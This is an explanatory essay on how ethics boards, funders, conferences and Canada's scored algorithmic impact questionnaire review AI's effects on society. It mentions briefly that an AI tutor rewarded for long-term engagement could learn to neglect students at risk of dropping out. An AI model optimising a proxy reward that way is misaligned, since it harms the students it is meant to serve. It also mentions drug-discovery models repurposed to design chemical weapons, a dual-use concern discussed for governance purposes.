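# Ongoing ethical review and impact assessment of AI: how they oversee its effects on society

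## What ethical review and impact assessment are, and why AI strains them

In an ethical review, a body examines a planned or running activity and judges whether it is acceptable and on what conditions. An impact assessment is a structured, documented forecast of a system's effects on people, groups and institutions, with measures to reduce harm (mitigation). Both practices are decades older than today's AI. Ethical review usually follows a model from medical research, and impact assessment usually follows one from environmental law. Universities, governments and companies have since adopted both to oversee AI's effects on society.

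The review methods borrowed from other fields fit AI badly. A clinical trial has a protocol and a dam has drawings, so a reviewer can see roughly what will happen if the work goes ahead. Reviewers of AI often have to assess a model while its developers are still finding out what it can do and nobody can list its later uses. The people who control the model may also gain a great deal of power from it, which medical boards and dam assessors have had little practice weighing.

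### Research ethics boards

The American system of research ethics boards grew out of a scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men's syphilis untreated. The journalist Jean Heller reported on the study in July 1972, using disclosures from the whistleblower Peter Buxtun. Congress held hearings, and President Nixon signed the National Research Act in July 1974, as Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf recount in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*. From then on, researchers funded by the health department had to obtain voluntary consent from participants and submit their studies to an institutional review board, according to *Effects on Research*, a short history by the CDC, the US public health agency. In 1991 the other federal departments adopted a shared version of the regulations, which researchers call the Common Rule. The country had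 about 2,300 boards by 2023.

Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), these boards have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. This is a binding review, meaning the activity can't go ahead without the reviewer's approval. The board also conducts follow-up reviews, which repeat the review after approval. Riskier studies get one at least once a year until they reach data analysis. Researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, unless a participant is in immediate danger. They must also report unanticipated problems promptly.

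The board may count only certain effects of a study as risks. Members weigh the dangers to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. But under *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a rule the government publishes online in the eCFR, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. Suppose a university wants to measure how well a chatbot can change volunteers' political opinions. The board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether their answers would stay private, but it should not consider how campaigns might use the findings.

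*International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 countries and found that only the United States forbids ethics bodies from considering the societal implications of proposed research. Eight countries require it and thirteen permit it. The stated purpose of the ban is to stop speculative, distant risks from blocking useful research. The paper points out that the ban can also protect participants, because a board that cannot count large benefits to society cannot use them to excuse harm to the people in the study. It also gives reasons to doubt that American boards would assess societal implications well, since members are chosen for their knowledge of science and research ethics and already have a heavy workload. In most of the countries, nobody knows how often ethics bodies consider societal implications or whether doing so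 has ever changed a project.

The Common Rule binds only federally funded research, and separate federal rules cover studies that support an application to the Food and Drug Administration. A company that trains an AI model with its own money falls outside both. Even under the Common Rule, much secondary research on publicly available information is exempt, so a federally funded team that builds a model from public web pages may never have its work reviewed by an ethics board.

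### Environmental impact assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 directed officials' attention to effects on the world at large. Congress listed "new and expanding technological advances" among the pressures that had led it to act. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section that follows it, a federal agency must write a detailed statement before taking a major action with significant effects on the environment. The statement covers the foreseeable effects, the harms the agency could not avoid, the alternatives (including doing nothing), the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The agency consults other bodies with relevant expertise and publishes the statement with their comments.

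Two features of this scheme matter for AI. First, the Act called for an account of "the environmental impact of the proposed action" until 2023, when Congress changed this to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The change may make little difference for a dam, but if a technology's effects are hard to foresee, it could excuse assessors from examining most of them. Second, the section requires agencies to disclose effects but not to choose the least harmful option, so an agency that has honestly described the damage may still go ahead.

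The Act does not expressly address what happens when the facts change after the statement is finished. Regulations introduced in the late 1970s required an agency to supplement its statement if it substantially changed the project, or if significant new circumstances or information came to light. The Supreme Court considered that duty in a dispute over the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. Opponents of the dam relied on two new documents described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*. One suggested that the dam would harm fishing downstream, and the other, a soil survey, could be read as predicting muddier water than the Army Corps of Engineers had forecast. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Court held that the Act's purposes and the regulations both sometimes require a supplement when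 new information emerges. It upheld the Corps' refusal to write one because judges should overturn such a decision only if it is arbitrary or capricious.

The 1969 law came to require agencies to reassess a project when significant new information appears, which is what a changing technology needs. But the agency that wants to build a dam is the first to judge whether new information is significant, and courts give that judgment considerable deference.

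### The problem of timing

Both practices focus mostly on the period before work starts. David Collingridge explained in 1980 that this is a poor time to judge a technology, because "[w]hen change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the legal scholar Noam Kolt in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, 2024). By the time the bad consequences are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and people's habits, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma.

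*Beyond Research Ethics*, a paper on research that joins neuroscience and computing, describes ethics boards as deciding from what their members already know, so their reviews leave out consequences nobody knows about. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a second review after the research, partly because approval beforehand has become a box-ticking hurdle for some researchers. That is too late to help the study under review, but the idea may suit AI better than medicine. Developers keep replacing and modifying AI systems, so a review of what the last version did is also evidence about the next one.

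Repeated review is the natural answer to the dilemma, but it works only if there is a period when the effects are visible and people can still change course. With AI that period may be short. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached a hundred million users within two months of its release in November 2022. But software is easier to alter than physical infrastructure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it in a day, though it cannot recall copies that other people have already made. How a developer releases a system therefore strongly affects whether a later review can still change anything.

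An AI system can also surprise its reviewers with an unexpected ability or an unexpected use of a known one. Kolt describes a model that failed completely at logic and mathematics questions until researchers simply trained it for longer, after which it answered almost perfectly. In a case of unexpected use, researchers took machine learning models meant for discovering drugs and adapted them to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours.

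Both examples are several years old, but the difference between them still matters when designing a review. Testing can reveal an unexpected ability if someone thinks to test for it, and the tests need to be repeated often because measured abilities are growing quickly from model to model. Unexpected uses depend on who gets hold of the system and what they want, so testing won't reveal them all, and reviewers also have to watch what happens after release.

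### Rare harms, and whether anyone can foresee them

Kolt is mainly concerned with harms that are rare and very large. Kolt argues that AI will produce "black swans", a term Nassim Taleb popularised for events with extreme impact that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Progress in AI is erratic, so harms can also arrive suddenly. Developers are racing each other and do not pay for diffuse damage, such as a decline in the reliability of public information, so they have little reason to spend money preventing it. Regulators could make them do so, but they tend to start from product safety law, which focuses on injuries to consumers rather than damage to institutions. Conventional risk analysis also encourages officials to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

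Kolt's remedy is to give more weight to worst cases. Under a rule called maximin, a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kolt follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks maximin is generally a bad guide to policy but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks. Kolt does not go as far as the precautionary principle, which would restrict a potentially hazardous technology for safety's sake, because going without useful AI has downsides too. Kolt also wants governments to monitor what the most advanced systems can do, compel disclosure, protect whistleblowers, and combine safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

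The argument about incentives seems right. The worst-case rule (maximin) is harder to use, because an assessor can imagine a catastrophe for nearly any system, and the rule offers little help in telling serious dangers from far-fetched ones. It would also go beyond the model of environmental impact assessment, since the Supreme Court held in the Elk Creek case that the dam's impact statement did not need a worst-case analysis.

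Ethical review and impact assessment assume that people can say something useful about harms that have not happened. Philosophers use the term "anticipatory ethics" for identifying a technology's ethical problems early enough to shape it. Some critics object on moral grounds, arguing that taking dramatic forecasts seriously lends credibility to companies' marketing and draws attention away from people AI is harming now. They also argue that ethicists who think only about the worst outcomes have nothing to offer in the more likely case that society survives but changes a great deal. Other critics object that the forecasts are bad because forecasters tend to infer a technology's effects from its design alone, ignoring the influence of institutions and users. For example, people predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in echo chambers and that synthetic text would by itself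 wreck democracy, but what happened was more complicated.

Defenders reply that assessors need only consider plausible extensions of today's systems, used in institutions like today's, and ask which features would make particular harms or benefits more likely. These forecasts are conditional, so assessors can make them without predicting how the world will turn out, endorsing the hype or treating any outcome as inevitable. Defenders also point to researchers' early warnings that machine learning would discriminate against minorities if organisations used it carelessly, which they count as a success because developers and regulators responded and the damage has been smaller than many feared.

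That example is weaker than it looks, because a harm that never appeared is equally good evidence that the warning was exaggerated. The more modest method still seems sound for the next generation of systems. The main disagreement is over AI powerful enough to transform most of society at once. Conditional forecasts can be useful for such AI if it develops from present designs and arrives in a world much like this one. Otherwise, they are close to guesswork.

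### Oversight, control and concentrated advantage

Even an accurate forecast of harm does not prevent it by itself. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which laws on AI often conflate. Control is operational and acts before or during a system's use to prevent failures, as when a filter blocks a dangerous answer. Oversight works after the event or through policy and governance, where people detect failures, repair them, or create incentives to avoid future ones. An appeal to a human official against an automated decision is one example of oversight.

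Ethical review and impact assessment are forms of oversight, and Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to carry it out. For example, a developer may hire people to attack a system before release and expose its weaknesses. The findings prevent harm only if an engineer fixes the fault or a manager holds back the release. Adding a person to the process does not guarantee control either, since an employee who merely approves what the computer has already decided provides only the appearance of human judgment. People also can oversee only what they understand well enough to notice when it goes wrong, which is difficult with the newest models.

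Oversight can also miss harms from AI systems that work exactly as their makers promised. One such harm is concentrated advantage, which is economic, political or military power that AI gives to a few people, companies or states and that others cannot readily match or check. If every hospital in a country assesses the same diagnostic tool, finds it accurate and fair, and buys it, the supplier gains power over the whole health service. Each hospital's assessment may be correct, but none has any reason to mention that power.

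An assessment that takes one system at a time tends to miss this build-up of power, because each of the many products and purchases involved adds only a little. The power also has no obvious victim, and assessors usually look for one. Kolt notes, for example, that a draft Canadian AI law defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The organisation that commissions the assessment is often the one that stands to gain, so a lead that outsiders might call dangerous is recorded as a benefit. This power takes different forms in companies, governments and armies, but in each case a reviewer has to look beyond the system to the position of whoever owns it.

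### Six questions to put to any regime

Arrangements for reviewing AI differ enormously in name and legal form. Six questions make it possible to compare them.

1. What triggers review? A trigger is the fact that makes a review compulsory, such as a type of use, a score, a change in the system or a date. For American research boards it is mostly human participants combined with federal money. Anything that avoids the trigger avoids the review, however dangerous it is.

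2. Who reviews? Most American boards belong to universities and hospitals that profit from the research they approve. Commercial boards have a different problem, as the Hastings Center essay points out: they depend on repeat business from the researchers they judge.

3. On what evidence? Reviewers who see only the developer's own description are unlikely to find an ability that the developer has missed, or a use it would rather not discuss.

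4. With what power? A binding review can stop a project. An advisory body gives advice that the decision-maker may reject, and its influence then depends on publicity, goodwill or the threat of resignation.

5. When is it repeated? A fixed date is easy to enforce but may fall long after the system has changed. A duty to reopen the assessment when significant new information appears is better suited to AI, as long as the developer is not the only judge of what is significant.

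6. Who may see the result? Environmental statements go to the public. Research boards rarely share their reviews even with boards at other institutions, and after fifty years there are still no clear criteria for judging whether those reviews are any good.

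## Stanford's review of AI research before funding

Most AI research at Stanford University never goes before a research ethics board, because the boards deal with human participants and the researchers are studying algorithms. In 2020 a group of professors there set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel that examines what a project might do to society. The university's AI institute withholds its grants until researchers have completed the review.

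The idea for the review came out of a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher, remarked in an email about the application that ethics boards look at risks to human subjects but not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, kept thinking about the remark and eventually proposed attaching a review to grant money, he recalls in *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, from Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences.

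The funding stage suited Stanford's review because academics are nearly always looking for funding. Checklists and voluntary ethics consultations mostly reach researchers who already care about ethics, and conferences review the work only when it is finished. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage", and it comes early enough for researchers to change their plans.

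### From statement to grant

The panel's partner is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which has run separate competitions for large team grants and small "seed" grants. Applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. Stanford University's instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest three parts for each risk: what could go wrong once the research leaves the lab, a principle that anyone in the field should follow to reduce the risk, and a design choice that applies the principle. For example, a team might be developing a sensing algorithm that employers could use to watch their staff. The team might adopt the principle that people should control what a sensor records about them, and promise to keep all the data on the user's device.

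The organisers began asking for principles and commitments after reading some early statements. Applicants had tended to name a risk and then explain why it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it.

HAI does its ordinary merit review first and sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund. This saves the panel from reading projects that would have failed anyway, but it also means HAI already favours every project the panel sees.

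At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. Early panelists came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. Each reader rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The researchers receive the unsigned comments but not the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply. The faculty chairs then handle the correspondence, partly so that panelists don't damage relations with their colleagues.

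In one of the large grants, for example, six faculty members wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the training data would cover students from varied backgrounds. It also warned that if the developers rewarded the system for keeping students engaged over the long term, it could learn to focus on the students most likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts in educational equity throughout the project. The panel accepted these commitments.

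The exchanges take one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Researchers put their replies and commitments in a written addendum, the panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. Researchers must go through the review to get the grant, but the panel's role is advisory. If the panel can't agree with a team, HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

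### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and three teams went through more than one round. At least one panelist was interested in vetoing several projects, but the panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's figures include only issues the researchers left out of their own statements.

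| Issue | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a research ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Use by hostile or oppressive actors ("dual use") | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panelists added at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 proposals, most often a harm to a particular group, such as poorer people struggling to use a tool. Panelists and researchers also spent time on consent and laboratory safety, which the ethics board should already cover.

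The panel accepted commitments of varying strength. The tutoring team agreed to a constraint on what it would build. Another team, from medicine and electrical engineering, proposed sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. In its first statement, the team said only that it would take privacy seriously. After a meeting and another round of comments, it promised to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel thought this was appropriate to the level of risk, but the promise would not bind a company that later sold a version without the protections.

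### Whether the review changed anything

The ESR's organisers surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects about the process, and 23 of them (66%) responded. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. These numbers are small. The 58% represents 15 people, five of whom only "somewhat" agreed, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

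Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name something specific they had changed. One, an engineer working on buildings and well-being, was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Another six said their projects were too new to point to a change, but they expected the review to have an effect. One researcher had already collected the data that the panel was asking about, so even a review before funding can come too late. Another complained that the last round of questions felt like busy work.

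The survey is decent evidence that researchers will tolerate the process. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, and people soon treat an unpopular review as a form to fill in without thinking. Most respondents even wanted the panel to have more power, with 20 of 26 agreeing at least somewhat that it should be able to reject proposals. Some interviewees were warier, including a medical researcher who doubted how much authority the ESR should have when, unlike an ethics board, it would not face serious consequences for passing too many harmful experiments.

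The survey can't show that the review improved the research, or even changed it. It had no comparison group, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some researchers might have made the same changes anyway. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that a few participants had applied to the program because of its ethics review, so the sample may lean towards people who already supported such reviews. The survey also left out the six large projects, all of which had to answer the panel's questions. Even when a researcher accurately reports that the panel influenced a design, the change may not have made anyone safer.

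The count of new issues is stronger evidence, because it comes from what panelists wrote and doesn't depend on researchers' memories or goodwill. It shows that outside readers regularly notice risks that a team has missed or left out of a one-page statement, but not how serious those risks were. Some researchers also found it hard to judge this from the panel's comments, and wanted the panel to tell them which concerns mattered most and whether the benefits outweighed them.

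### Five years of operation

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million of AI-related research, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) and the ESR's organisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder. They describe this as five years' experience, an average of a little over 30 proposals a year. The panel reviewed 41 in its first year, so the review had not grown.

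David Magnus, one of the founders, had identified scale as the biggest challenge, since a process that works for 40 proposals may not work for 400 or 4,000. The letter says ethical review takes extra time and expertise but gives no cost per proposal. The average project was worth about $400,000, so paying two professors to read each proposal would probably be cheap by comparison, but finding enough suitable professors is harder. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that junior researchers or staff could screen out about half the proposals before faculty read them.

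The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme already used a similar system. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes an ethics review of every proposal in line for funding, usually after the scientific evaluation. At the European Research Council, one of the programme's funding bodies, internal staff generally looked first at proposals with no immediate ethics issues and decided whether outside experts needed to screen them. A large funder can evidently run ethics checks routinely, though a routine check may involve much less conversation than Stanford's.

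The letter also reports that the most common risks over the five years were bias, which came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%) and loss of privacy (45%). None of the published categories covers concentrated advantage, though misuse comes closest because it includes surveillance by governments and employers. The instructions to applicants do not mention it either.

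Stanford University (2023) reported that other programs and schools on campus were exploring the ESR and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, found that researchers were also asking the panel for advice outside the grant process. In the 2024 letter, the Stanford group suggested that NSF applicants, who already write a statement on how their work could benefit society, should also describe how it could do harm.

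Stanford still uses the review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which had an August 2026 deadline, required every applicant to include a one-page ESR statement and made the panel's recommendation one of seven selection criteria. HAI expected to make about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each.

### Review when the research is finished

AI conferences review ethics at the end of a project, when researchers submit a paper, rather than before funding. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors for statements on their work's broader impact in 2020. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) summarises studies of these statements, which found that authors often opted out or wrote very little, and that many stressed the benefits while avoiding the harms. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers only on ethical conditions and rejected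 one on ethical grounds.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether reviewers' ethical objections change the research. The team studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

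The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers, checked the likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. They then compared each new version with the old one to see what the authors had done about the flagged concern.

In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to it. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by toning down a claim or discussing possible harms. Only 76 papers (17%) showed changes to the methods or procedures in question, such as adding safety tests, removing identifying details or asking participants for consent.

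To learn why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers and interviewed three authors. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but dropped those concessions after a rejection. Reviewers at the next conference may never learn about the earlier flag, and they may not raise the concern themselves, since usually only one of ICLR's three to five reviewers had raised it. One author said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

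The 83% of papers without a change of method should not all count as failures, because some reviewers may have been wrong and the authors right to carry on. The sample also excludes flagged papers that ICLR accepted and any projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 papers with real changes may have changed for unrelated reasons. The study is a good measure of how much influence reviewers keep once authors have nothing more to gain from them, which seems to be very little.

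This 17% can't be compared with Stanford's 58% to show that early review works better, because the 17% comes from outsiders comparing versions of papers and the 58% comes from grant winners describing their own work. Someone could run a similar test on the ESR by checking finished papers against the commitments in the addenda. Early review still has one clear advantage, because applicants often only have to change a plan to satisfy a critic, while authors who have finished their experiments must redo work.

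Nishi and colleagues want conferences to move some of their review earlier too, by requiring an ethics submission before the full paper. They also recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and explain whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the problem without being bound by the earlier verdict.

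### Projects out of reach, and promises nobody checks

The ESR can impose conditions only on researchers who seek HAI funding. When critics ask whether the panel threatens academic freedom, its founders answer that researchers who dislike its conditions can look for funding elsewhere. The argument is fair, but the team with the most worrying project can just as easily do the same. The panel also doesn't review research that companies fund themselves. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting other scarce resources, such as interns or new staff positions. For a company training large models, computing time would be the obvious choice. Its managers would still have to want the review, and could drop it when it became inconvenient.

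The panel faces Collingridge's dilemma with the projects it does reach. In their statements, applicants must imagine what others will do with results that don't exist yet, and an unexpected result could make their answers obsolete within months. The founders saw this problem in the first year and planned to ask for a short ethics update in each project's annual report. Under the 2026 call, winners of seed grants must report their findings, impact, future plans and publications at the end of the year, but they don't have to report new risks or say whether they did what they promised the panel.

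Neither the first-year paper nor the 2024 letter reports how many teams kept their commitments. American research ethics boards have a narrow scope, but they do follow up on riskier studies. A lighter form of follow-up would suit small grants. HAI could ask each team for a paragraph comparing the finished work with the addendum, and send only the surprising ones back to the panel.

One project in Stanford HAI's letter suggests what such a second look could add. The researchers planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, and realised from the examples in the ESR's instructions that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel urged them to do more, so they consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They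 then returned to the panel, though no rule required them to, and this led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

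## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Stanford's panel can review only a limited number of projects because professors read every proposal. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which officials must complete before their department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people. A formula turns their answers into a score, which places the system on one of four levels. Systems on higher levels need more outside scrutiny, more human involvement and approval from more senior officials.

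The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets rules for how departments operate, made the AIA compulsory in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Board launched the Directive in March 2019, and all new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the Board's civil service staff, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance.

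### Which systems need an assessment

The Directive requires a department to complete an AIA when a system makes or helps make an "administrative decision", meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit applications, deciding who can enter the country and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. If a chatbot summarises an applicant's file and an officer reads the summary before deciding, the department still needs an AIA.

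The Directive also covers systems that don't use AI. A set of simple rules counts if it replaces human judgment, but a program that only checks whether applicants are 18, as the regulations require, does not. Because the scope is this broad, officials don't have to argue about what AI is, and the Directive covers new kinds of AI without being amended.

The Directive has large exclusions, though. It covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces. It doesn't bind national security systems, although departments should follow as much of it as security allows. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Systems that only support research or policy-making are also exempt, so a department could use AI without an AIA to help design a benefit for millions of people, but would need an AIA before using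 AI to assess even one real application.

### From answers to a score

The current AIA has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists them all. Officials first explain why they want to automate, whether they considered other ways of working, and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system. These questions resemble the alternatives section of an American environmental impact statement. Later questions ask whether the algorithm is a trade secret, how long the effects of a decision could last, and whether the training data represent the people the system will serve. The mitigation questions ask whom the department has consulted and what protections it has, such as bias tests, records of each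 decision and a way for people to appeal.

The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the formula deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I, for decisions with little or no impact. Level II runs up to 50% and Level III up to 75%. Anything higher is at Level IV, for the most serious impacts.

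Suppose a department buys a machine learning system to help decide applications for a disability benefit. The system reads each person's application and medical records, then recommends approval or refusal to an officer. The Secretariat's page gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the example scores below are plausible guesses.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Example score | Main reasons for the example score |
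|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 | Disadvantaged applicants, frequent lawsuits, risk of fraud |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 | An outside company built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 | Trade secret, hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 | Needs judgment, and a wrong refusal could cost someone months of income |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 | Medical and financial records from several sources |
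| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 | |

The raw score is 93 out of 169, or 55%, which puts the system on Level III. Suppose the department has tested for bias, set up an appeals process and kept good records, and scores 64 of the 77 mitigation points. That is 83%, enough for the 15% reduction, which lowers the score to 79.05 points, or 47% of 169, and moves the system to Level II.

### What each level requires

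The table below lists the main duties. All but the peer review rule come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the latest amendments. The peer review rule comes from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people that a system makes or assists the decision | Same as Level I | Also direct them to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
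| Explanation | Publish how the system works in general | Also give individual reasons for refusals and regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
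| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, here usually the one who runs the program that will use the system. The deputy head is the department's top official. Approval comes from outside the department only at Level IV.

Dropping the benefits system from Level III to Level II removes two important safeguards: the department's top official no longer has to approve the system, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. Level II therefore allows full automation, but the department would have to update the AIA before removing its officers, because that would change how the system functions. Full automation might then raise the score again.

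### What the score rewards

The 15% reduction gives officials a reason to plan protections early, and they can see in advance which ones would count. But the reduction is all or nothing. The benefits system would stay on Level III with 61 mitigation points (79%) and drop to Level II with 62, and the remaining 15 points would bring no further reduction.

The reduction also changes the level only when the raw score is a little above a boundary, up to about 29%, 59% or 88%. If the benefits system's raw score had been 103 instead of 93, the same protections would have lowered it from 61% to 52%, which is still Level III. Adding protections does not lower the level of a system whose score is in the middle of a band, though the department may still want them for other reasons.

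The formula doesn't measure whether the protections address the system's main risks. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still earn 62 points from other measures. It could also earn most of its points for privacy and record-keeping even if the main danger is that the system refuses too many people with a rare illness.

Adding up the risks creates another problem, because a system can score very high in one area and still get a moderate total. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision type, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%. That puts it at Level II, where it can decide without a human. No real system would score zero on everything else, but even adding the maximum for data only brings the total to 68%, or Level III. To reach Level IV, a system has to be risky in nearly every way the questionnaire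 measures, so a simple system built in-house could fall short even if its mistakes were grave and permanent.

The hardest rule to defend is that officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A few questions let them answer "unsure", but the one about whether the algorithm will be hard to explain offers only yes or no. Under the rule, a department that has investigated a supplier's product and found it opaque should answer yes, while one that hasn't been able to find out should pick the lower-scoring answer. AI is often hard to predict, so an assessment should treat missing knowledge as a reason for more scrutiny.

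Officials also score their own projects, and they can experiment with the answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page describes an older version of the online tool that kept answers on the user's computer, where the government couldn't see them. This let teams explore safer designs in private, but it would also have let them look for wording that produced a lower impact level. In Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey described two early criticisms, that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

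The questionnaire barely addresses concentrated advantage. It includes questions about who built the system, whether the algorithm is secret, and whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system fails for a long time. A department could learn from its answers that it depends too heavily on one supplier. But each AIA covers one system, and the questions about impact concern individuals and the environment, so no department has to consider a supplier's combined influence over the government.

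### Peer review as a check on the score

The main outside check on the answers is peer review. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work, and they can come from universities, other government bodies, civil society groups or private firms. A review might take one to three months. The Government of Canada tells reviewers to first compare the AIA with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has discussed and addressed it.

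Reviewers then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself, which they should be able to access where possible. They report major problems separately from minor ones, and the major ones often require substantial changes before launch. This review is much more thorough than that of Stanford's panel, which reads one-page statements, although both groups of reviewers get much of their information from the people they review.

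The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. The reviewers only advise, so the department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The assistant deputy minister considers the report before launch. The department must also publish the review before the system goes live, but if security, privacy or intellectual property is at stake, it can instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer.

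Level I systems don't need a peer review, so reviewers can correct a department that overstates its system's risks but not one that understates them enough to be rated Level I. The check would work better if reviewers also looked at a random sample of Level I systems.

### When departments must repeat the assessment

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. Many questions change between the two rounds. For example, officials first say whether they will test for bias, and later whether they have done so. The department has to publish only the second set of results on the government's public data portal.

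After launch, the department must review and update the AIA on a schedule, and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat doesn't set an interval, but it suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV. It reasons, much as Collingridge did, that officials cannot fully anticipate the risks of automated decisions while a system is in development.

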